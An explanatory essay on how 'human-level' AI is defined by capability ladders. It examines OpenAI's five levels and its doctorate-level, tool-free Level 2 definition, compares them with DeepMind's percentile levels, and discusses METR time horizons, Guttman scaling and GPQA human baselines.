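# Defining "human-level" AI by capability levels: the doctorate-level comparison and the tool-free condition

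## OpenAI's five levels and the definition of Level 2

AI companies often describe their progress by comparing their systems with people, usually using the term "human-level." The term is imprecise because people differ enormously in what they know and in how much they can do without a computer or a library. A capability ladder is meant to make the comparison more precise. It is an ordered set of levels, each with a description of what a system at that level can do. In July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff a ladder with five levels. Level 2 compares a system with a person who has a doctorate and is working without tools.

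OpenAI's five levels are supposed to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no settled definition but roughly means a single system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Earlier programs could do only one kind of task, such as playing chess or translating. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, a Fortune article by Goldman (2024), quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". TIME has illustrated the idea with a system that could run a complex coding project from start to finish or write a Pulitzer-worthy novel. Most people in paid work could do neither, so a system might well meet OpenAI's definition without being able to do what TIME describes.

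### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, by Rachel Metz and Shirin Ghaffary, made the levels public on July 11, 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had presented the levels to employees at an all-hands meeting that Tuesday and planned to share them with investors and others outside the company. Executives and other senior leaders had developed the levels. The company considered them a work in progress. It planned to gather comments from employees, investors and its board, and might adjust the levels over time. Researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed their own five-level scale in November 2023.

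Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with a short label for each level, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* copied the labels. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went through the levels again in a November 2024 interview for *How To Build The Future* (2024), a series by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. There are thus three wordings of the levels, and they differ more than one might expect.

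| Level | Label in OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's description | Altman, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The AI of 2024, able to converse with people | "these chatbots" |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving on a par with a doctorate-educated person who has no tools | "these reasoners" |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf | Longer tasks, with many steps in some environment and requests for human help where needed |
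| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that comes up with new innovations | Something like a scientist, exploring a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same | The work of Level 4 at the scale of a whole company; "slightly amorphous" |

The first two columns differ widely at Level 4, because even a search engine can aid in invention, while very few things can invent on their own. At Level 2 the label is only "human-level", and Bloomberg's description adds that the human has a doctorate-level education and no access to tools.

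Bloomberg's description of Level 2 is the one other writers have repeated. In this description, called the Level 2 sentence here, a Level 2 system can handle "basic problem-solving tasks as well as" a person who has a "doctorate-level education" but cannot use "any tools". Bloomberg printed the sentence without quotation marks, straight after a statement from the spokesperson, so it is probably a journalist's paraphrase of what OpenAI told the agency. Its exact wording is therefore weaker evidence than the label of what OpenAI's leaders had in mind. But the sentence is much more specific than the label, and a definition is of little use if nobody can test it.

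OpenAI told employees that it believed it was at Level 1 and about to reach Level 2. At the same meeting, its leaders demonstrated a research project that used GPT-4. An unnamed person familiar with the discussion told Bloomberg that OpenAI thought the project showed some new skills that amounted to human-like reasoning. When asked about this, the spokesperson said that OpenAI was always testing new capabilities internally. Bloomberg's report doesn't include any test scores or explain how OpenAI would determine that it had reached Level 2.

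Goldman also noticed that AGI appears nowhere on the list. It might begin at Level 4, Level 5, or some Level 6 that OpenAI had not mentioned. She suspected that the vagueness suited the company, because saying it was "nearly at Level 2" let it signal that it was neither lagging behind nor racing ahead, and because declaring AGI would have commercial consequences under its contract with Microsoft. Her explanation of the motives is guesswork, but the list does not say where AGI begins, as Altman later more or less conceded. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that he told Bloomberg in January 2025 that, for each of the five levels, one could find people who would call it AGI. He saw this as a reason for having levels, since they would give "some more specific grounding" than the yes-or-no question of whether AGI had arrived.

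### Reasoning models and the claim to Level 2

The name "Reasoners" is easier to understand in light of the reasoning models OpenAI was building at the time. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a user's text, one small piece at a time. When a user asks a question, the likeliest continuation is an answer, so an ordinary model starts writing one immediately. This often goes wrong on problems with several steps, because the model starts its answer before working through them. A chain of thought addresses this by having the model write out intermediate steps before the answer. A reasoning model is a large language model that developers have trained to produce long chains of thought without being prompted to, usually by rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer.

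OpenAI's first model of this kind was o1, developed under the code name Strawberry and released as a preview in September 2024. According to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024), GPT-4o, the company's flagship at the time, began answering immediately, while o1 could plan its approach and even try several before replying. o1 was most immediately useful in mathematics, science and coding, where problems often have one right answer that someone can check.

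Altman quickly became more confident that o1 had reached Level 2. On September 18, at a T-Mobile event, he placed it at the beginning of that level. About two weeks later, with the model still in preview, he told developers at OpenAI's own conference that "we clearly got to level two", according to the transcript in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024). In the Y Combinator interview he said "we think we got there". To support his claim, he gave the developers only his impression that o1 was "a very smart model" and did some impressive tasks. He did not show that it met the definition of Level 2. He also described the levels loosely, listing the five names and adding "like, roughly", and in November he introduced them as a best guess at the order in which things would come.

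The claim could still be true, but all this shows that OpenAI was using the levels to tell staff, customers and founders where it thought it stood and what it meant to build next. In September Altman said that the most exciting thing about Level 2 was how quickly it would make Level 3 possible. Using the levels this way doesn't require agreement on how to measure any of them.

In July, Axios suggested that OpenAI and its competitors might only be moving their "hand-waving" from one set of words to another, and that "human-level problem solving" could turn out to be as hard to specify as AGI. This is a good objection to the label alone, but the Level 2 definition partly addresses it by specifying a person with a doctorate-level education working without tools.

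### The draft of September 2024

In June 2025, Wired reported on an unpublished OpenAI paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", that describes the levels at greater length. Wired had seen a draft from September 2024, the month of the o1 preview. In the wording Wired quotes, Level 2 covers tasks that might take a trained expert an hour, and the definition no longer includes the doctorate comparison or the condition about tools.

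Unlike the Level 2 sentence, which specifies the person but leaves the task vague, the draft specifies the size of the task and is less strict about the person. A trained expert might be a tax accountant or an electrician without a doctorate. Such people also do an hour's work with the usual tools of their trade, so the natural reading of the draft is that the expert has tools. A system could meet one definition and fail the other. Suppose a model answers hard chemistry exam questions from memory as well as a chemist could, but loses track whenever it has to reconcile a folder of invoices with a bank statement. It has a fair claim to be a Reasoner under the Level 2 sentence, but it falls short of the draft's standard on an ordinary piece of office work.

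OpenAI never released the paper, and the reason is disputed. Wired cited the partnership with Microsoft as one reason, but OpenAI denied this. Outsiders have had to rely on Bloomberg's report, the passages in Wired and Altman's public remarks.

In September 2026 OpenAI also described its progress without comparing AI to a person, by publishing figures on the automation of its own research. One was the number of experiments that each active experimenter runs, which reached a record in August 2026, on a count that began in January 2025. OpenAI links the rise to wider use of Codex, its coding agent, but adds that the computing power available to its researchers also grew a good deal over the period. It calls such figures relatively easy to measure but sometimes hard to interpret. The Level 2 sentence, by contrast, is roughly clear in meaning but cannot be measured as it stands.

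### What the Level 2 sentence leaves open

Anyone testing a system against the definition would first have to decide which problems count as basic, what "as well as" requires, which doctorate holder sets the standard, who has to work without which tools, and how many fields the system must cover. The following sections discuss these questions.

The word "basic" is hard to reconcile with the comparison to someone with a doctorate. A doctorate makes no difference to problems as basic as long division, and few people would call a problem basic if a doctorate did make a difference. OpenAI may have meant questions that demand advanced knowledge but are short and have a definite answer. Altman came close to saying so in the Y Combinator interview, where he called o1 very smart on "a closed-end, well-defined task in a certain area". Much of what people learn during a doctorate falls outside that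 description, including how to choose a question worth asking and how to recognize, after a year of work, that the question was a bad one.

The phrase "as well as" can be read in more than one way. The usual way to compare a system with people is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The human baseline is the score that a sample of people gets on it under stated conditions. If a benchmark has 100 chemistry questions and a group of chemists with doctorates averages 70 correct answers, a model that also gets 70 does as well as the chemists on average. The best chemist in the group may still have scored 90. The model may have missed questions that every chemist found easy and made up for them on questions that none of them could do. It may also have taken a minute over a question that took a chemist half an hour, which would put it well past human level in speed.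 An equal average is the simplest reading of "as well as", but someone who wants to rely on the system's answers might reasonably ask for more.

The definition is as vague about the person as it is about the task. Bloomberg's phrase, "doctorate-level education", could include people who did the training but never got the degree. More importantly, it doesn't specify whether the problem is in the person's field. A physicist is an expert on a physics problem but an intelligent amateur on one in medieval law, and the two cases would produce very different baselines.

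A tool here is anything outside the person or model that helps with the task, such as paper, a calculator, a search engine, or a code interpreter, which runs code the model writes. Read strictly, the Level 2 definition rules out tools only for the human, so a model with a search engine could be compared with a person working from memory and still qualify. On the other reading, neither may use tools. This second reading seems fairer, but the wording doesn't require it.

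A language model by itself only produces text. Everything else depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its task, controls how much of the earlier work it can still access, and provides tools. A claim that a model worked without tools is therefore also a claim about the harness, and anyone who makes it has to decide which of the harness's functions count as help.

The Level 2 sentence, as Bloomberg printed it, covers both a system that solves problems at doctorate level in one domain and a system that does so in many. A person with a doctorate meets that standard in one domain or a few neighbouring ones. A system that equals a chemist at chemistry and a historian at history has done something that no single doctorate holder is likely to manage. If it equals the chemist but is hopeless at history, it has matched a person with a doctorate, but many people would still hesitate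 to call it human-level.

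## What the levels measure and whether they come in order

OpenAI's levels are roles, so a system counts as a reasoner, an agent or an organization depending on the kind of work it can take over. Other ladders rank systems by the share of people they outperform or by the length of the tasks they can complete. Numbering the levels on any of these ladders suggests that a system at Level 4 can also do whatever Levels 1 to 3 require. This has to be true when the levels are shares of people, since a system that outperforms 90% of people also outperforms 50% of them. It may well be false when the levels are roles, because a system could be good enough to run a small shop and still fail a first-year physics exam.

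### Google DeepMind's percentile levels

In *Position* (November 2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale based on the share of people a system outperforms. They reviewed nine definitions of AGI, including the Turing test and OpenAI's "economically valuable work", and complained that many leave unclear which tasks and which people count. They proposed a table instead of a single threshold, with rows for performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and columns for generality. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are theirs, from 2023, and they call the placements approximate.

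| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None yet |
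| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with the writing of people who are literate and fluent in English. Without this restriction, some levels would be trivial to reach. Most adults can't program, so a system that wrote one working line of code would be above the median. The restriction also makes the Level 2 sentence look more modest. A chemist with a doctorate is far better at chemistry than most adults but fairly ordinary among chemists, so a system that only matched her might be Competent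 at chemistry rather than Expert.

A system earns a level in the general column by reaching that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but still Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging overall. But Morris and colleagues didn't say what share of tasks counts as "most", and they deliberately proposed no benchmark, so these placements are informed opinion. A later revision renamed Level 4 from Virtuoso to Exceptional but didn't fix this problem.

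"Levels of AGI" also separates what a system can do from what people get out of it. It rates DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it drew better than most people can. In practice the system might only have been Competent, since few users knew how to write the prompts that brought out its best work. The levels rate what a system could do, which is sensible for anticipating risks but less helpful to someone deciding whether to buy the product.

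The idea of using levels came partly from cars. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes a scale of driving automation from Level 0, where the human does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Morris and colleagues credit the scale with making discussions of policy and progress clearer, and they hoped levels would do the same for AI. The analogy is loose, because the driving levels describe how much of the job the human still has to do, not how well the car drives. They also didn't arrive in order. Waymo opened a Level 4 driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and Honda began leasing the first approved Level 3 cars the following March.

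The Google DeepMind paper has a separate list of six levels of autonomy, which is its closest equivalent to the driving scale. The list runs from no AI through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people may still prefer less of it, just as a driving instructor will want a car with no automation even when self-driving cars are widespread. OpenAI combines capability and autonomy in one list and puts agents in the middle. Agents come last on DeepMind's autonomy list, and the DeepMind researchers expect that level to need a system that beats 99% of skilled adults at most tasks. Part of the difference is in how the two lists use the word "agent", since the agent Altman described can ask a person for help.

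### Why higher percentiles include lower ones

Levels are nested if any system that meets a higher one must also meet every lower one. Percentile levels are nested. For a fixed list of tasks, let F(c) be the share on which a system does at least as well as c% of skilled adults. Any task on which the system reaches the 90th percentile is also one on which it reaches the 50th, so F(50) ≥ F(90). Suppose a general level requires F(c) ≥ q, where q is whatever share one takes "most" to mean. If F(90) ≥ q, then F(50) ≥ q, so an Expert system is also Competent.

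The argument works only if q is the same on every row. If a designer required 90% of tasks at the Competent level but only 60% at the Expert level, a system that performed at Expert level on 70 tasks out of 100 and failed the other 30 would be Expert without being Competent. The tasks and the people used for comparison must also stay the same. The Google DeepMind table makes an exception at the lowest level, where it compares Emerging systems with unskilled humans, but the levels stay in order as long as the median skilled adult outperforms the unskilled one.

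Nesting of this kind follows from logic alone, so it provides no information about AI. Anyone who has run a marathon has also run ten kilometres. Percentiles also do not measure how far apart two levels of skill are. Getting from the 50th percentile to the 90th might take far less progress than getting from the 99th to the very top, or far more, depending on how skill is spread among the people being compared.

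OpenAI's levels are roles, and the idea of an organization does not include the idea of a reasoner. OpenAI could have made each level include the ones below it, for example by defining an agent as a reasoner that can also act on its own for several days. But then a system that managed a warehouse for a month and failed a chemistry exam would still be at Level 1, with the chatbots of 2024, and the levels would be in order but not very useful. Without such a rule, only evidence can show whether systems that reach one level can also do what the lower levels require.

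### A test for cumulative levels

The sociologist Louis Guttman worked on the same question in the 1940s, with questionnaires in mind. He wanted to know when a set of yes-or-no items forms a cumulative scale, so that anyone who passes a harder item also passes all the easier ones. Five levels allow 32 different patterns of passes and failures. Only six of them fit a cumulative scale: failing everything, passing only Level 1, passing Levels 1 and 2, and so on up to passing all five. To test a group of systems, one finds the closest of these six patterns for each system and counts how many entries would have to change to match it. Each such entry is an error, and the coefficient of reproducibility is

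coefficient = 1 − (errors ÷ responses)

where the number of responses is the number of systems times the number of levels. A perfect scale scores 1. Guttman's usual minimum for calling something a scale was 0.90.

The four systems in this example are invented.

| Invented system | Chatbot | Reasoner | Agent | Innovator | Organization | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | No | No | 0 |
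| B | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |

Systems A and B fit the scale. System C makes discoveries but can't work alone for days, so one entry would have to change for it to fit. System D runs a business but doesn't invent anything or reason like someone with a doctorate, so two entries would have to change. That makes 3 errors in 20 responses, and the coefficient is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85, which is below Guttman's minimum.

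Even 0.85 is only 0.10 above the score from guessing that every system was a chatbot and nothing more, which would get 15 of the 20 entries right without any notion of a scale. The result is also sensitive to the order of the levels. If Innovators came before Agents, System C would fit perfectly and the coefficient would rise to 0.90. The reordered levels would just qualify as a scale, even though one of the four systems would still be running an organization without being able to reason.

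Applying the test to real systems would be harder, because nobody has agreed on pass marks. Agents would come early in the order if they only had to work alone for ten minutes, but late if they had to do so for ten days. The test could also find a scale where none exists. New models tend to be better than old ones at nearly everything, so a company's successive models would look cumulative even if the levels were unrelated. Odd cases like C and D are the informative ones.

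### Manheim's objections to OpenAI's ladder

David Manheim, a researcher who works on risks from AI, argued in July 2024 that systems like these were entirely possible. He was relying on press reports and acknowledged that OpenAI's full scheme might address his objection, though he doubted it. He thought the five descriptions were different applications or outcomes, not levels, and that OpenAI had put them in order probably to persuade people that its progress would be predictable.

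He questioned the order of the levels by comparing AI with people. Plenty of human agents do their jobs well without being able to solve problems at doctorate level, and many organizations run grocery stores, taxi companies and factories with nobody on staff who has a doctorate. So he saw no obvious reason why an AI that does the work of an organization would first have to be a Reasoner or an Innovator. He was also unsure whether AI would be able to innovate before or after it could work independently for days. He thought OpenAI's next major model might be an organization that can't innovate, an agent below doctorate level, or an innovator that needs supervision.

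This counts against any claim that the levels must come in order, but less against a forecast that they will, such as Altman's version of the ladder. Human agents don't need a doctorate, but they have years of practice at noticing their own mistakes and changing plans. A language model may only get this from the kind of training that makes it a reasoner.

Manheim also objected to describing the levels as steps towards "human-level" problem solving, as Bloomberg had, because he thought the higher ones described superintelligence. He used the definitions of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls an intellect superintelligent if it greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains, and who distinguishes three forms. Manheim suggested that Level 2 was arguably already speed superintelligence, a mind like a human one but much faster, since a model that solves problems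 as well as someone with a doctorate does so far faster and recalls more. Level 4 might be quality superintelligence, a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter, if the innovations are ones that humans haven't managed. Level 5 looked like collective superintelligence, a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance is far superior.

I would put less weight on this than on the order.

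A fast Level 2 system would not necessarily match Bostrom's fast mind, which can do everything a human mind can, because the Level 2 description requires only basic problem-solving. Innovation doesn't require superintelligence either, since human scientists innovate. An AI that did the work of a ten-person bakery would be a collective of sorts, but not one far superior to the bakery. Manheim himself noted that OpenAI might mean systems only as capable as people or human organizations. The objection still holds if Level 5 means a system that could do the work of any organization, which is one way to read the label.

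People who replied to Manheim mostly agreed that the order made little sense. One commenter doubted that a human scale could fit language models, because a model might reason like a six-year-old or a fourteen-year-old, depending on the context, while having memorized more doctorate-level facts than any person. Since models were already superhuman in speed and recall, he expected any model that could carry out long projects to be a superhuman agent from the start. He therefore thought that Agents and Organizations would arrive close together, and that Reasoners and Innovators would too, though less closely.

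Another commenter thought that some levels would merge. Reasoning about an unfamiliar problem involves acting like an agent, because the reasoner has to set itself subgoals, check them and change course. If this ability came late, reasoning at the level of very intelligent people might arrive with it. An agent that can work independently could also coordinate copies of itself, so an organization might be little more than many agents. On this view none of the levels is superintelligence, but a system that could both run organizations and reason at a research level could soon produce it.

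If some levels collapse into one, systems would pass or fail them together. A Guttman test would then show no errors, and the scale would be perfectly cumulative, even though it had fewer than five distinct levels.

### Task length and METR's horizons

The length of task a system can complete has become the most widely quoted measure of progress towards agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced its version in March 2025. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task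 length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

In its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the point where (t/h)^β equals 1/4, which is always shorter than h, and much shorter if β is small.

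The horizon measures how difficult tasks are by how long they take people. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours. The horizon therefore can't show directly whether a system can act for several days on a user's behalf, which is how Bloomberg describes Level 3.

The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for the full version of o1 in December 2024, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals.

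| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This means that β in the formula fell, so the newer model's failures depend less on task length. Its two horizons imply that it would still fail about 5% of six-minute tasks. The intervals are wide enough that the doubling may be partly noise. Lee quotes a warning from METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

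These figures also allow a rough check on the September 2024 draft of OpenAI's levels, which put Level 2 at tasks that might take a trained expert an hour. At 50% success, o1 fell short of an hour, although Altman had already said that OpenAI had reached Level 2, and GPT-5 was well over an hour. At 80% success, GPT-5.2 was the first model in the table to reach an hour, and it barely did. The figures cover only software tasks, but the draft didn't limit Level 2 to programmers' work.

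METR ran out of hard tasks soon afterwards. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The result caused some alarm online, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied that 50% is a low bar and that the chart doesn't measure reliable performance. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he added that the chart covers only software, and that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters and not from better models. On reliability, METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that the result would be sensitive to a few broken ones. It expects the 99% trend to resemble those at 50% and 80%, but this is an extrapolation.

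Length levels are nested only on the fitted curve, which always slopes downwards. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Length is therefore not the main difference between the tasks it always solves and those it never solves.

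Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar problem in the scale as a whole. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Levels set at 3, 10 and 30 minutes would be nearly equal in difficulty.

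The growth rate seems more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) is a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

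### The order in which capabilities arrived

On the loosest reading of OpenAI's labels, Level 4 came before Level 1. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at this task. It can't hold a conversation, but it is surely "AI that can aid in invention", which is the Level 4 label. Researchers had it in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

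New mathematics also came early. In December 2023, nine months before the o1 preview, Google DeepMind announced that FunSearch had found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known. (A cap set is a collection of points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line.) FunSearch paired a language model with a program that scored the model's attempts and kept the good ones. The model was weak at reasoning, but it could make a vast number of attempts. This is close to Manheim's innovator that can't be left alone, but only on the few problems where a program can score the answer.

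Altman's description of Level 4 is stricter, and neither AlphaFold nor FunSearch closely resembles the scientist he had in mind. On his reading of the levels, the order has held up better. The length of tasks that models could complete grew quickly after the o1 preview of September 2024, as he had predicted. But it grew fairly smoothly, and there is no date on which reasoners became agents. This fits the view that the two levels are not fully distinct.

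Reasoning ability itself can vary by subject, so a model that leads in one may trail in another. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

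Agents are much less reliable at ordinary work than the longest horizons suggest. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code to run finished models. Some of the rise may have come from staff handing over different tasks as they learned what agents can do, rather than from changes in the models.

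Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted such data into 80% horizons and got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap arises because METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, and Naam says an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Even then, the benchmark estimates would be about three or four times too long.

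The remaining gap probably has to do with the tasks themselves. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that every METR task can be graded automatically, that none involves other agents, and that few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He concludes that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. This goes too far, since the same agents have also been improving at OpenAI's messy tasks, though from a much lower level. METR concedes much of the criticism and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Epoch's staff ran a small test of real work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met Epoch's standard for employees.

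METR has since added harder and more open-ended tasks, and published the update on November 20, 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Exponential growth continues on tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is a fair sample of an Innovator's work, because nobody can look up whether the idea is good. Models have improved here too, with newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" where those of a year earlier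 were clearly below it.

Similarly, OpenAI's researchers told the company that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some specialists in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, had worked out solutions with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Researchers still thought they were better at picking promising directions, though one was not at all sure this would last.

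The best evidence on Level 5 comes from a METR study of Anthropic, published earlier in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. Such self-reports are often too generous, but even half that figure would be well above the gain for the company as a whole. This suggests that an organization's performance depends on more than the productivity of its individual agents, and that Levels 3 and 5 remain distinct.

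## The person with a doctorate as the standard

Level 2 is the only one of OpenAI's five levels that Bloomberg described by comparison with a particular kind of person. Its reference group, the people whose performance sets the standard, is people with a doctorate-level education. Anyone can check whether someone has a doctorate, but universities award it for a piece of original research, usually several years' work on a narrow question. Examiners judge that research and don't test whether the candidate can solve problems that other people have set. The degree also never expires. A chemist who defended her thesis in 1995 and has run a hotel ever since still has a doctorate-level education, but she would probably do worse on a chemistry test than a third-year doctoral student.

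People who build tests mostly care more about the skill than the credential. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe science tasks they built at OpenAI with the help of "PhD scientists", a group that includes doctoral candidates, though a caption in the same paper says that all of these experts hold the degree. This inconsistency does little harm to the tasks, because a good candidate near the end of a doctorate knows as much as someone who has just finished. But it means that "PhD-level" usually describes how hard a question is and only loosely who can answer it.

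### GPQA and its two groups of people

The benchmark closest to the Level 2 sentence is GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. It consists of difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, its purpose was to support experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Such experiments need questions that a clever person outside the field can't answer with a search engine, so the benchmark has scores for two groups of people.

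An expert in the field wrote each question. Two other experts in that field then tried to answer it, as did skilled people from other fields, who had unrestricted web access. *USA* (2026), which uses the benchmark in work on training language agents, reports that these outsiders held doctorates in other sciences. It also lists three nested sets of questions: extended (546), main (448) and "Diamond" (198). Diamond contains the questions on which both experts agreed with the official answer and most outsiders answered incorrectly. AI companies nearly always report their scores on Diamond.

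The human scores usually cited are for the larger benchmark. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives 65% for experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field, and 34% for outsiders, who averaged over half an hour per question. Random guessing would score 25%.

Rein and colleagues also report a corrected expert score of 74%, which discounts clear mistakes that the experts recognized afterwards. *Sanity Checks* instead describes it as discounting questions that the experts later considered flawed. It's reasonable to remove flawed questions for everyone, but models' scores aren't corrected for mistakes they recognize afterwards, so the experts' uncorrected 65% is the fairer figure to compare with a model's score.

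Summaries of GPQA nearly always mention that the outsiders had web access, but they tend to leave out what the experts could use. Neither *USA* nor *Sanity Checks* gives the experts' conditions. This makes the Level 2 sentence harder to apply, because these accounts don't establish that the 65% is the score of experts working from memory.

### The same degree in and out of its field

The gap between 65% and 34% is larger than it looks, because both scores include lucky guesses. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With four options, the expected score is

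score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

A score of 65% gives a k of about 53%, and a score of 34% gives 12%. So although both groups had a doctorate-level education, the experts knew the answer to about half of the questions, while the outsiders, even with web access, knew about one in eight. People can often rule out an option or two rather than guess blindly, but the correction is good enough to show the scale of the difference.

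GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). This was already higher than the outsiders' score. If the Level 2 description refers to a person with a doctorate in any subject, then on GPQA OpenAI had a Level 2 system eight months before it showed the levels to its staff and placed itself at Level 1. OpenAI presumably meant someone working in their own field, or some harder kind of problem.

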